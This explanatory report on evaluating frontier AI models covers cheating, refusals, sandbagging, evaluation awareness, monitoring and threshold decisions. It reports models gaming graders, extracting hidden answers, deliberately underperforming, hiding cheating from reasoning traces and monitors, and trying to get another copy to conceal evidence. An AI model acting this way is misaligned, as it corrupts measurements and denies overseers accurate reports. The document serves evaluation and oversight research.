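Models attempt to cheat more often than they succeed. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that every model checked had attempted forbidden or out-of-scope actions in the institute's cyber tests. AISI used an automated monitor to find these attempts. GPT-5.4's rate of attempts was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. More capable models did not consistently cheat more often,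 and AISI suspects that the details of their training matter. AISI also reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and to its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated them.

An attempt to cheat inflates the score only if it turns a failure into a success. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends first checking how often cheating occurs in successful and in failed runs. If nearly all of it occurs in failed runs, the capability estimate is probably not inflated by much, although the cheating may still be a safety concern.

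The evaluator also needs clear rules about what counts as cheating. CAISI's old instructions for CVE-Bench told models not to look up any additional information about a flaw. But CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* says the center's staff considered it reasonable to download the target's source code, as human researchers often do. A model that followed the old instructions strictly could therefore score lower than an equally skilled one that ignored them. The new instructions allow models to inspect the source code but forbid them to look up exploits or detailed analyses of the flaw.

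In a cyber test, the evaluator wants to predict what the model would do against a real target, which has no grading system to attack. Kirgis and colleagues make the similar point that a success is informative only if it would survive a small change in the setup. Some people object that a success should count however the model achieved it, because finding an unexpected shortcut is itself a sign of ability. This is partly true of cyber tests, since a model that breaks into the grading system has shown that it can break into something.

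### How reward hacking changes a time horizon

METR's time horizon results for two OpenAI models show how much the treatment of cheating can matter. By the definition in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should complete about half of the tasks that take a human expert two hours, though the model itself may need only a few minutes. When METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), o3 had a 50% time horizon of about 110 minutes.

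To estimate the horizon, METR runs a model on software tasks of many lengths and fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures. The chance of success on a task of length *t* is

*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))),

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 8 hours and β is 0.7, the model should succeed on 80% of 2-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. Now suppose that reward hacking raises its success rate on the 32-hour tasks to 80%. A curve of the same steepness that passes through this point has a 50% time horizon of 128 hours.

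The estimate is therefore sensitive to a few results on long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* makes the related criticism that, because of the logistic fit, a new model that solves just one more task is almost guaranteed to continue METR's trend line.

#### GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol

According to OpenAI, METR's initial estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers found that some of the successes came from reward hacking. Without credit for those, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. OpenAI recommends that evaluators state which successes they disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on that decision.

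The same correction did not settle the matter for GPT-5.6 Sol. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported a higher rate of detected cheating than for any other public model it had tested in the same basic harness. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

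| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Counting the runs as failures assumes the model couldn't have done the tasks without cheating, but cheating may simply have been easier, so the 11.3-hour figure could be too low. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that this figure, taken literally, would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

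Discarding the runs avoided that assumption but left METR with no data on several long tasks that are especially useful for estimating the horizon. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. The remaining runs may also be unrepresentative, because a model might be more likely to cheat on tasks that are difficult for it.

Counting the runs as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do. It also produces an estimate far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Any cheating the reviewers missed would inflate all three figures. METR believes the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

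METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on the long-term trend in capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. This is reasonable when the main test fails, but relying on OpenAI's scores makes the conclusion less independent of the developer. A trend is also weak evidence against a sudden jump in capabilities, which is one thing the test should detect.

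### Refusals

Most scoring systems record a refusal as a failure. Some refusals are explicit, but a model may also stop working without explanation or do something only loosely related to the task. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) got unexpectedly low scores when they ran agents on Cybench, as they report in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, a paper with contributors from UK AISI, CAISI, METR and several other organisations. When they read some of the transcripts, they found agents that had called key steps too dangerous or given up halfway through.

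Suppose a model solves 35 of 100 tasks, fails 35 and refuses 30. If refusals count as failures, the score is 35%. Leaving them out raises the score to 50%, but this assumes the model would have done equally well on the tasks it refused, which may be the most dangerous or difficult ones. If it could have solved all 30, the score would be 65%. A developer whose threshold is between 35% and 65% can't draw a conclusion until someone repeats the refused tasks with a low-refusal model.

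The number of refusals depends on how the evaluator treats excuses. Some of the agents that Dubois and colleagues studied abandoned a task after claiming that it was unsolvable or that the environment was faulty, and the researchers classified this as an indirect refusal. Such a claim may be true, so the evaluator should run a known solution in the same environment before counting it as a refusal.

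### Sandbagging

Sandbagging is difficult to detect from a model's actions alone, because a deliberate but plausible wrong answer may leave a transcript that looks just like an honest failure. The model's reasoning can be more revealing. Kirgis and colleagues cite earlier research in which o3 reasoned that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions and should answer incorrectly on purpose.

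One way to test for sandbagging is to give the model a reason to do badly and see whether its score drops. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research did this with GPT-5.5. Apollo set up a situation in which it appeared that high scores might lead the developer to block the model's deployment or remove the ability through further training. GPT-5.5 still scored 100% on both versions of a question-answering test and 99.6% on another sandbagging task.

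Apollo also read the reasoning traces for signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. It found at least moderate signs in 52% of the samples with the incentive and 0% of those in the comparison condition.

The scores are strong evidence that GPT-5.5 did not sandbag in this test, but weaker evidence of what it would do if it believed the threat was real. A model that suspects its honesty is being tested has a reason to answer honestly, even if it would otherwise sandbag. The difference between the conditions suggests that the incentive itself made GPT-5.5 suspect a test.

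The 48% of samples without such signs are somewhat reassuring, because the near-perfect scores mean that the model answered almost all of those correctly too. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. A more convincing experiment would make the incentive less conspicuous, for instance by placing it in a long company document, and check whether scores stayed high as signs of suspicion became rarer.

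In April 2025, the Frontier Model Forum did not yet consider sandbagging a significant risk. Apollo's scores for GPT-5.5 are consistent with that view, at least in the situations Apollo tested. But the o3 example makes it harder to justify leaving sandbagging out of an evaluation altogether. To show that a model lacks a dangerous capability, a developer has to consider whether the model might be hiding it, even if this is unlikely.

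If the evaluator finds sandbagging, they have no reliable formula for correcting the score. Adding back the difference between the two conditions would account for the effect of that incentive, but the model might also be holding back in the comparison condition. Experiments with password-locked models showed that fine-tuning on good demonstrations can recover some hidden abilities. Until someone has tried this, the original score is only a lower bound on the model's ability.

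### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It doesn't always change the score, but it can raise or lower it. A model might hold back to avoid retraining, try harder because it expects a grade, or take actions it would avoid on a real system. Claude's belief that real companies were part of an exercise contributed to the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July 2026.

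Small details can reveal to a model that it is being tested. AgentHarm measures whether agents carry out harmful requests. Dubois and colleagues note that its error messages showed the model a file path containing the word "benchmark", and that researchers discovered this only later. Placeholder names, unrealistically tidy files and a hidden flag might have the same effect. Evaluators can remove some of these clues, but a model that has read about capture-the-flag exercises will probably always recognise one.

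An automated search can look for words such as "test", "scenario" and "roleplay" in the model's reasoning. The search will produce many false alarms in programming tasks, where a model has ordinary reasons to write about tests. It will also miss cases where the model is aware that it is being tested but doesn't say so. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a model's failure to mention a test doesn't rule out awareness, and describes measuring unspoken awareness as an open research problem.

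The most useful check is to run the same tasks with and without the clues that the model is being tested. If the score stays the same, awareness probably didn't affect it much, provided the clues changed whether the model believed it was being tested. If the score changes, the result from the more realistic version is usually a better guide to real use. The evaluator should still publish both results, along with how often the model mentioned being tested. Removing the runs in which the model expressed awareness could bias the score, since longer or harder tasks may give it more opportunities to notice.

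### What people and scanners read

One run can involve thousands of actions, so people rarely read every transcript in full. Random sampling gives an overall impression but can easily miss rare behaviour. Dubois and colleagues suggest adding runs that are likely to be informative:

- successes that took suspiciously few steps
- runs that ended near a token or step limit
- tasks on which repeated attempts gave very different results
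- cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easier ones

Reviewers can cover more transcripts by reading only the beginning and end of some. When an action looks suspicious, a few messages before and after it often provide enough context.

Scanners are automated tools that search the transcripts. A simple one looks for fixed phrases, which works well for standard error messages such as "command not found" but less well for refusals. In the Cybench example, the researchers searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", but found that models also refused in other words. They then had a language model read whole transcripts and sort them into four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal.

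A language model needs careful instructions to analyse transcripts well. It sometimes starts solving the task itself, refuses to analyse the transcript or reports things that aren't in it. Dubois and colleagues recommend asking the model to give an explanation before its verdict and to cite the passages that support the verdict. They also suggest dividing long transcripts into parts, because models can overlook details in the middle.

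CAISI found that its scanners identified shortcuts more reliably when they were given the intended solution. It began with deliberately oversensitive scanners that flagged, for example, every internet search or every success that differed from the intended solution. People then reviewed the results and refined the criteria. CAISI also combines the verdicts of several models and uses their disagreements to find unclear rules.

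#### Testing the scanner

A scanner, like an automated grader, needs to be checked against human judgement. The people who label the transcripts shouldn't see the scanner's verdicts, and their sample should include successful runs, failed runs, uncertain cases and runs the scanner didn't flag.

Dubois and colleagues tested their refusal scanner on 400 samples. Its F1 score was 0.998 out of 1. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged transcripts that contain a refusal) with recall (the share of refusals that the scanner finds). When the scanner had to choose among four categories, it was correct 99.0% of the time.

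These are excellent results for a fairly clear-cut behaviour, but they don't show that a scanner would be as good at finding sandbagging. Only one researcher labelled the samples. The team also revised the definition of an indirect refusal and then checked the scanner against the same validation set again. Kirgis and colleagues recommend validating on samples that weren't used to refine the criteria whenever possible.

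Scanners are harder to use when the behaviour they look for is rare. Suppose a model has 1,000 successful runs and cheated in 20 of them. A scanner that catches 90% of the cheating and wrongly flags 5% of the honest runs will flag 67 runs, 18 with cheating and 49 without. If the evaluator automatically counts all 67 as failures, 49 honest successes will be wrongly marked as failures. Having people read the flagged runs avoids this and is still much faster than having them read all 1,000.

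The scanner also missed two cases among the 933 runs it didn't flag. If someone reads 100 of those runs at random and finds no cheating, the 95% upper limit on the cheating rate is still about 3%, or 28 runs. A broader scanner helps more than a small random check. For example, the evaluator could flag all internet use and have people read only those runs.

Once people have confirmed the cheating, the evaluator has to correct for it consistently. CAISI suggests removing the affected runs by hand if there are few. If cheating is common, it suggests building the check into the scoring so that a run that breaks the rules automatically fails. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol show why it is worth also publishing the score under other ways of treating runs with cheating.

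### What reasoning traces add

Reasoning traces can show why a model took an action, or that it considered one and decided against it. In Apollo's test, GPT-5.5 often suspected that it was being tested, which its answers alone would not have shown. Traces can also help distinguish honest mistakes from intentional ones. If a trace shows that the model worked out the correct answer before submitting a different one, the evaluator has evidence of sandbagging.

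The traces are incomplete, however. AISI found that models often cheated without writing any reasoning about it. Claude Opus 4.7 varies how much it reasons before each action, and it rarely wrote anything about the action that AISI's monitor had flagged. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. When asked afterwards, the models did not reliably disclose what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

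Evaluators therefore also need the record of the model's actions. A request to a website or a change to a grading file leaves evidence even if the model never mentions it. Sandbagging on a written question may leave no such evidence, so losing access to readable reasoning would hinder detection more in that case. In September 2026, developers said that their models' reasoning was becoming harder to monitor.

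If a developer penalises a model for writing about forbidden actions, the model may learn to leave them out of its reasoning but still take them. METR considers it a good sign that OpenAI avoids training against the reasoning in this way, and that the company detected and shared incidents of misbehaviour by GPT-5.6 Sol. In some of these, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR would be more worried if a future model showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. It says evaluators can't rule this out with ordinary pre-release tests and would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

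## Deciding whether a threshold has been reached and reporting it

After evaluators correct a score for refusals and cheating, someone must still decide whether the model has reached a capability threshold. The threshold describes an ability in words, such as giving a novice meaningful help with a known biological weapon, while the score is a percentage on a set of questions, so the developer needs a rule that connects the two. The developer should write down this rule before seeing the score.

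### From a score to a finding

OpenAI uses "indicative thresholds", which are scores on individual tests that suggest a model may have reached a capability threshold. The GPT-6 Astra system card gives four for the High level in biology. Three are roughly the score of an expert who did better than 80% of the experts who took the test. The fourth, for tacit knowledge, is the score for giving the most common expert answer to every question.

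| Test | Questions | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if every refusal counts as a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, some with images | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, errors in published protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench, errors in unpublished protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

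OpenAI counted three of the four as above the threshold and treated Astra as High. The tacit knowledge result depends on how the evaluator scores refusals. Astra falls well below the experts if refusals count as failures and well above them if they count as successes. OpenAI counted them as successes because this gives an upper bound, which a developer needs if it wants to avoid missing a danger. But a developer that picked the method after seeing both scores could choose the result it preferred. The rule therefore has to cover refusals, cheating, the model version and the budget, as well as the threshold score.

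Choosing that score is harder for more advanced capabilities. At the High level, OpenAI could test specialists and use their results. The Critical level in biology concerns help for experts who want to create something new, so OpenAI uses four tests of biological design, such as predicting which altered virus shells will assemble properly. It surveyed 14 outside experts to help set the indicative thresholds for three of the tests, and it acknowledges that each of these was difficult to set. Astra scored below the indicative thresholds on all four tests. On the virus shell test, its predictions had a correlation of 0.528 with the laboratory results, against an indicative threshold of 0.600.

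The Frontier Model Forum suggests two other ways to set such a score. Developers can use results from realistic trials to learn which test scores correspond to real ability, or they can rely on expert judgement and add a safety margin. Because so few trials exist for calibration, most developers will have to use the second method. The Forum acknowledges that its report gives no detailed guidance on when a capability becomes concerning enough to require safeguards.

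### Margins for error and for later elicitation

Suppose a developer has set the threshold at 60%, and a new model scores 42%. The statistical margin of error is 6 points, about what a 260-question test would give, so the true score could plausibly be as high as 48%.

That is still only what the model can do with today's prompts and tools. The Forum notes that outside users often find better techniques soon after a release, and recommends adding a margin for this. If the developer adds 10 points, the total is 42 + 6 + 10 = 58%. This is only 2 points below the threshold, but the developer can still report that the model lacks the capability.

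The finding no longer holds if performance is still rising with the token budget. Suppose the score rose by 4 points when the evaluator last doubled the number of tokens. If that continues, three more doublings will add 12 points, bringing the total to 42 + 12 + 6 = 60%. An attacker could then reach the threshold by using eight times as many tokens, without any of the better techniques that the 10 points were supposed to cover. The developer would have to test with larger budgets until the score levels off, then add the margin to the new score.

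Uncertainty about the line can also invalidate the finding. If the 60% is an average from a dozen experts, it might have a margin of error of 8 points. The two random errors combine to √(6² + 8²) = 10 points. With another 10 points added for later elicitation, the model would need to be 20 points below the line to support the finding, but it is only 18 points below.

Astra's refusal-adjusted score on ProtocolQA was 45.4%, below the indicative threshold of 54%. With only 108 questions, however, the margin of error could be as much as 9 points, which puts the upper end of the range slightly above the threshold even before allowing for better elicitation. OpenAI did not rely on this test to show that Astra was safe, and doing so would have been a mistake.

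The elicitation margin has no standard size. For a model that is a small improvement on its predecessor, the Forum suggests estimating the margin from how much elicitation helped in earlier assessments. A larger jump calls for new experiments. Past gains vary a lot. METR's work on agents built with GPT-4 added 8 points, which a 10-point margin would cover, but larger token budgets have since added almost 12 points on Humanity's Last Exam.

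A developer can also give the finding an expiry date and retest the model when that date arrives. This works for a model on the developer's own servers, because the developer can add safeguards later. It offers little protection once the weights are public, so a developer that plans to publish them needs a wider safety margin from the start.

### Absence, presence and precaution

Showing that a model lacks a capability requires evidence that it was trying during the test and that it would fail even with good elicitation. The Astra card describes a test of sandbagging in which OpenAI told Astra to underperform on the WMDP questions about weapons-related knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught less than 11% of the answers Astra deliberately got wrong, but nearly all of those GPT-5.6 Sol deliberately got wrong. OpenAI concludes that it probably could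 not catch covert sandbagging reliably.

OpenAI asked Astra to do this, so it is not evidence that Astra underperformed without being asked. However, the finding that Astra is below Critical in biology now depends more on the assumption that Astra performed as well as it could, and on the alignment tests that support this assumption.

To show that a model has a capability, evaluators need a genuine success on a task that matches the threshold. Poor elicitation doesn't undermine such a finding, since the model succeeded anyway. But evaluators have to rule out leaked solutions and shortcuts, and show that the tasks cover enough of what the threshold describes. For example, a single exploit against one old program would not show that a model can break into many hardened systems.

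Often the evidence doesn't settle whether a model has reached a threshold. The developer can then act as if the model had the capability. OpenAI describes its High designation for Astra in biology as precautionary, and says that laboratory uplift studies might eventually change the conclusion. This is a sensible way to avoid delaying safeguards for months, but it blocks some biologists' legitimate questions and gives the developer less reason to find out whether the danger is real.

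When a developer takes precautions because it "cannot rule out" that a model has crossed a threshold, readers can easily think the model has been shown to cross it. The phrase is also vague about likelihood, since an evaluator might use it whether the chance is 5% or 80%. Giving a rough probability would help decision-makers.

Developers rely more on precaution and expert judgement when their tests are saturated. OpenAI is considering retiring two of its four High-level biology tests because they may be saturated. A developer can still use a saturated test to justify keeping existing safeguards, but must build harder tests or ask specialists to assess the model's work to learn whether the newest model is more dangerous than the previous one.

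### How OpenAI reached its finding on Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced as a precaution that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold. It had reached that conclusion the day before, with only a few days of preliminary results and some expert assessments. A developer that waited for proof would have kept running the model under weaker controls in the meantime.

The 1 September finding was that Astra had the capability, so it needed different evidence. The perfect score on ExploitBench couldn't provide it, because the benchmark uses known flaws and the threshold concerns unknown ones. OpenAI also found a clear sign of contamination in one task, where Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled another published flaw in the same engine and used that to take control.

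OpenAI says it based its conclusion on all the evidence together and doesn't rank the tests. But the expert-led assessments match the threshold's wording most closely and probably influenced the conclusion most. The experts supervised Astra for safety and checked its results, but weren't allowed to give it ideas or steer its research. Astra received a goal, the target's source code and builds, standard research tools and web access. It could use up to 64 subagents, which are additional agents that work on parts of the problem.

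After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser. The experts discovered that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public version, and it succeeded in another 12 hours. Without this second step, OpenAI could have claimed only that Astra could defeat a browser with weaker protections. The attack on the operating system took less than 12 hours.

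Irregular's external tests are harder to interpret. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its successes included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. These results support the claim that its skills extend to many systems. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

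The failures in Irregular's tests don't invalidate the successes in OpenAI's own laboratory, since Irregular may have used a different harness or budget. But the evidence about the best-protected systems therefore comes mainly from OpenAI. OpenAI describes Astra's capability in terms close to the first part of its definition, which requires success against "many" systems. Even if OpenAI tested too few systems to meet that part, the browser attack may meet the second, which covers new kinds of attack, although it is debatable whether a chain of exploits counts as a new strategy.

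### How Anthropic reached its findings on Claude Opus 5.5

Three weeks later, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 5.5, a model close to one it had already assessed, had reached either of two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns help with making known weapons, and CB-2 concerns new ones. In its *System Card* (2026) for the model, dated 22 September, Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

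The CB-1 finding is worded as a precaution and continues existing practice. Anthropic had treated Claude Opus 5 the same way in July, and it later did the same for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

Anthropic based its CB-2 decision for Opus 5.5 on a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 describes them as the same model with different safeguards. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the biological and chemical evaluations, and it still had several of the weaknesses that had led Anthropic to place Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic believes these weaknesses limit how well the model could replace scarce human experts.

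Comparing a new model with a similar earlier one is efficient, but it carries over any mistake in the earlier judgement. In June, Anthropic described its CB-2 decision on the earlier Mythos 5 as much less clear than those on previous models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, notes that Anthropic depends on evaluations that need a lot of human work. The newest automated CB-2 test that MCNAIR knew of dated from May. With new models arriving a few weeks apart, Anthropic would struggle to repeat the human studies each time, which is probably why it relied on a comparison.

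The argument from weaknesses also depends on who the attacker is. CB-2 concerns whether a well-resourced team could use the model in place of extremely specialised expertise. If the team has a few competent scientists, they might notice and correct the model's mistakes. The model's weaknesses are reassuring only if correcting those mistakes takes the specialised expertise the team lacks.

For AI research, Anthropic judged that Opus 5.5 is far from replacing its research scientists and engineers. The company's internal measures also showed no sustained doubling in the pace of development that it could attribute to AI. Attribution matters because pace also depends on staff and computing power. If a company doubled its pace while increasing both by 50%, AI would account for a speedup of only about 1.3 times, assuming that output grows in proportion to resources.

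Measuring the pace of real work avoids the problem of saturated tests. In *Claude Opus 5*, a review of the Opus 5 card, the commentator thezvi complained that the autonomy evaluations were fully saturated and that Anthropic was "going on vibes". A measured change in the company's output would be better evidence than an impression. But a sustained acceleration is visible only after it has gone on for some time, and the measurement mostly reflects the models that staff were already using. Outsiders also can't easily check it.

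Anthropic adds that external testing was consistent with its finding on AI research. According to its *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), METR and Frontier Design were among the organisations that tested the model before release.

OpenAI placed Astra below the High level in AI self-improvement based on research tasks. Astra fixed 78% of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's experiments, which was below the company's indicative threshold. Tests like this can give warning before a model changes how the company works, but they cover only a few parts of research.

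Neither company's findings are easy to compare over time. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updates to the thresholds for novel weapons and the automation of AI research. A statement in September that a model is "below CB-2" may therefore mean something different from the same statement in the spring.

### Who makes the decision

Besides separating testers from developers, a company can have the testers report their findings and someone else decide what to do, as the Forum describes. The testers can then concentrate on the evidence without having to defend the launch date. The Forum says the decision-maker should have the authority to stop a deployment or a training run, and should formally accept any remaining risk. If several teams share this responsibility, nobody may be accountable for the result.

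At OpenAI, an internal report on Astra's safeguards went to the Safety Advisory Group, which made a recommendation. The company's leadership then decided that the safeguards were sufficient for release.

The arrangement protects the testers' judgement but leaves the final decision to company leaders, who also care about revenue and competitors. The testers should therefore write down and date their finding before the leaders see it. If the leaders disagree, the record will show whether they disputed the evidence or accepted the risk.

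Some developers also use methodology reviewers, who check how the assessment team worked and whether another reasonable method would change the conclusion. A reviewer of Astra's tacit knowledge score might exclude refusals, as SecureBio did in its own tests of the model. That would give a score of about 86%, still above the 80% threshold. Astra would then reach the threshold on that test as long as refusals were not counted as failures, even without the extreme assumption that every refusal hid a correct answer.

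#### Preregistration

Preregistration means recording the questions, test procedures, scoring criteria and statistical analysis before an assessment starts. This makes it harder to keep trying analyses until one gives the desired result, or to change the threshold after seeing the score. It also lets reviewers object while the plan is still easy to change.

The Forum considers preregistration undesirable in some cases, because the science of evaluation is new and teams often discover flaws in a test only while running it. OpenAI's work on Astra includes examples of such flaws. In one biology test, the model had to identify which proteins in each set of five would bind to a target, without being told that only one would. Some interim versions of the model worked this out because the name of a setting in the test environment included "single_true". In a cyber test, OpenAI found that the public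 grader couldn't reliably identify the cause of a crash, so it built a better one. A team that had to follow its original plan exactly would have reported worse results.

The plan should be open to change for this reason, but this is only a weak argument against having one. A team can record each change with its date and reason, and report the result under both the old and new methods where possible. OpenAI did something similar when it replaced the faulty protein test and another biology test. It published Astra's results on both old tests one last time, so readers can see that Astra was below the old indicative thresholds as well as the new ones.

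### What a report should contain

Outsiders can judge a finding only if the developer publishes enough about how it reached that finding. In 2025, Tegan McCaslin and colleagues proposed a checklist called STREAM (Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports). Its first version covers benchmarks for chemical and biological risks and has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | What the developer should report |
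|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | The capability and threat that the test concerns, the results that would indicate the capability is present or absent, and an example question with an answer |
| Test and scoring | The number and type of questions, how the marking criteria were written and checked, who or what marked the answers, and how that marking was checked |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and the prompts, tools and settings |
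| Model's performance | Representative scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Comparison | Who the human participants were, how they worked and how they scored, or why there were none and what the developer used instead |
| Interpretation | The overall conclusion, the evidence that would have changed it, predictions about future performance, the time allowed for interpretation before deployment, and any notable disagreements |

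The last group is the most useful for judging whether the company made its decision carefully. A team with two days to interpret results before a launch is in a worse position than one with three weeks, even if the scores are identical. STREAM's first version doesn't cover uplift studies, red teaming or cyber tests, but most of the questions about interpretation would also apply to them.

#### Three reports from 2025

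Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM checklist to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, chosen because they were among the most detailed at the time. Some STREAM criteria are alternatives to each other, and the comparison counts 23 criteria. Eight were each fully met by at least one report, another eight were each partly met by at least one, and the remaining seven were not met by any.

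Each report would have done much better if it had copied the best features of the others. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test but only 8 of 22 for another. The best result on any test was 11 of 23 for the Claude 4 report and 5 of 19 for the Gemini report.

Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people, which made the results hard to interpret. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, Gemini outperformed the experts on three of the six tests and may have matched them on the other three. However, the experts had taken a harder version of one of the tests, on virology, which gave Gemini an advantage in that comparison.

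The o3 report had a different problem with the same virology test. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. A reader of the report would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran its recommended version, in which the model has to find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

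Reed and colleagues single out three of the seven criteria that no report met: including an example question, giving full details of elicitation and specifying what evidence would have led to a different conclusion. The lack of an example question mattered most for private tests. Anthropic's report on Claude 4, for instance, described a set of 33 questions about biological weapons without making clear whether the model had to recall facts or plan a series of steps.

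The study is a limited basis for judging the companies. The reports came out before STREAM, so the developers could not have followed it. All three researchers also helped write the standard, and they acknowledge that reasonable people could apply it differently. They reduced this problem by recording reasons for each judgement, discussing disagreements and inviting the companies to respond. They had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed.

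OpenAI's Astra card from September 2026 supports that impression on some points. OpenAI now uses SecureBio's recommended version of the virology test. It also gives the number of questions, the size of the expert group and the indicative threshold for each of the virology and protocol tests. The thresholds partly show what would have changed the conclusion. But OpenAI doesn't explain how it combines them, so readers can't tell whether Astra would still have been classified as High if it had exceeded the thresholds on two tests instead of three.

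Reed and colleagues suggest that developers publish an example of evidence that would indicate substantially higher risk than expected, without committing to apply it mechanically. This is compatible with the Forum's reservation about preregistration, because developers could still revise their interpretation if a test turned out to be faulty.

### Disclosure and hazardous detail

Developers have several reasons to leave things out of a report. An example question might help someone make a weapon, published questions might end up in training data, and a description of the harness might help competitors. Only the first is a safety reason, and a developer should say which reason applies.

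Most of the information STREAM requires can be published with little risk. An attacker learns almost nothing useful from the number of questions, the experts' scores or the margin of error. Reed and colleagues recommend removing the most sensitive part of an example question, such as the name of the pathogen. Publishing one question also does little to contaminate a private test.

Elicitation is harder to report, because instructions that draw out a model's best performance in virology might also work for an attacker. Reed and colleagues propose giving the full details to an independent third party, which would check them and publicly confirm that the work followed good practice. STREAM counts this confirmation as meeting the criterion when the developer withholds details for security reasons. The confirmation is much more useful if the third party also states what it was shown, because a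 statement that "the elicitation was adequate" could be based on a review of every transcript or on an hour-long presentation by the developer.

For Astra, OpenAI shared its detailed biological threat scenarios with selected outsiders but didn't publish them. It also withheld the names of the browser and operating system that Astra had attacked, along with the technical details, because some systems might still be unpatched. Once the maintainers have fixed the flaws and users have had time to update, OpenAI could publish enough detail for other researchers to judge how hardened the targets were.

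## Choosing external evaluators and defining their task

A system card may say that outside experts tested a model but not explain what they did. They may have rerun the developer's own tests, designed new ones or written questions for the developer to use. A developer that wants a second opinion on its conclusion has to define a task that can provide one, then find someone able to do it.

### Three functions and their limits

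The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) sorts external work into three kinds by purpose. Confirmation means checking the developer's own work, by replicating it, reviewing the method or reviewing the whole argument. Robustness testing means examining the same claim by a method the evaluator chooses. Supplementation means giving the developer expertise or staff that it lacks.

| Task | What the evaluator does | What it can find | What it misses |
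|---|---|---|---|
| Replication | Reruns the developer's tests with the same prompts and scoring | Bugs, biased scoring, results that depend on small changes in wording or settings | Flaws in the design of the test, since a rerun repeats them |
| Review of the method | Examines the design of the tests | Tests of the wrong skill, gaps in coverage, poor statistics | Faults that appear only when the test runs |
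| Review of the whole argument | Traces the reasoning from the results to the conclusion | Unsupported steps, neglected evidence, circular arguments | Differences between the documents and what happened in practice |
| Robustness testing | Tests the model by its own methods | Abilities and risks that the developer's tests don't cover | Anything beyond the evaluator's own skill, time and access |
| Supplementation | Designs tests or does specialist work for the developer | Threats and technical details that the developer's staff would overlook | Errors in the developer's conclusion, which the evaluator doesn't examine |

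Evaluators rarely replicate every result. They usually pick those that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. If a developer reports a score of 58% against a threshold of 60%, a rerun might show that the grader rejected some correct answers and the true score is 62%. To replicate a result, the evaluator needs a nearly identical version of the model and the exact prompts and scoring rules, and the developer may not want to share these.

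For example, rerunning OpenAI's version of the virology test would probably not have revealed the gap between o1 and o3 that SecureBio found with a harder version.

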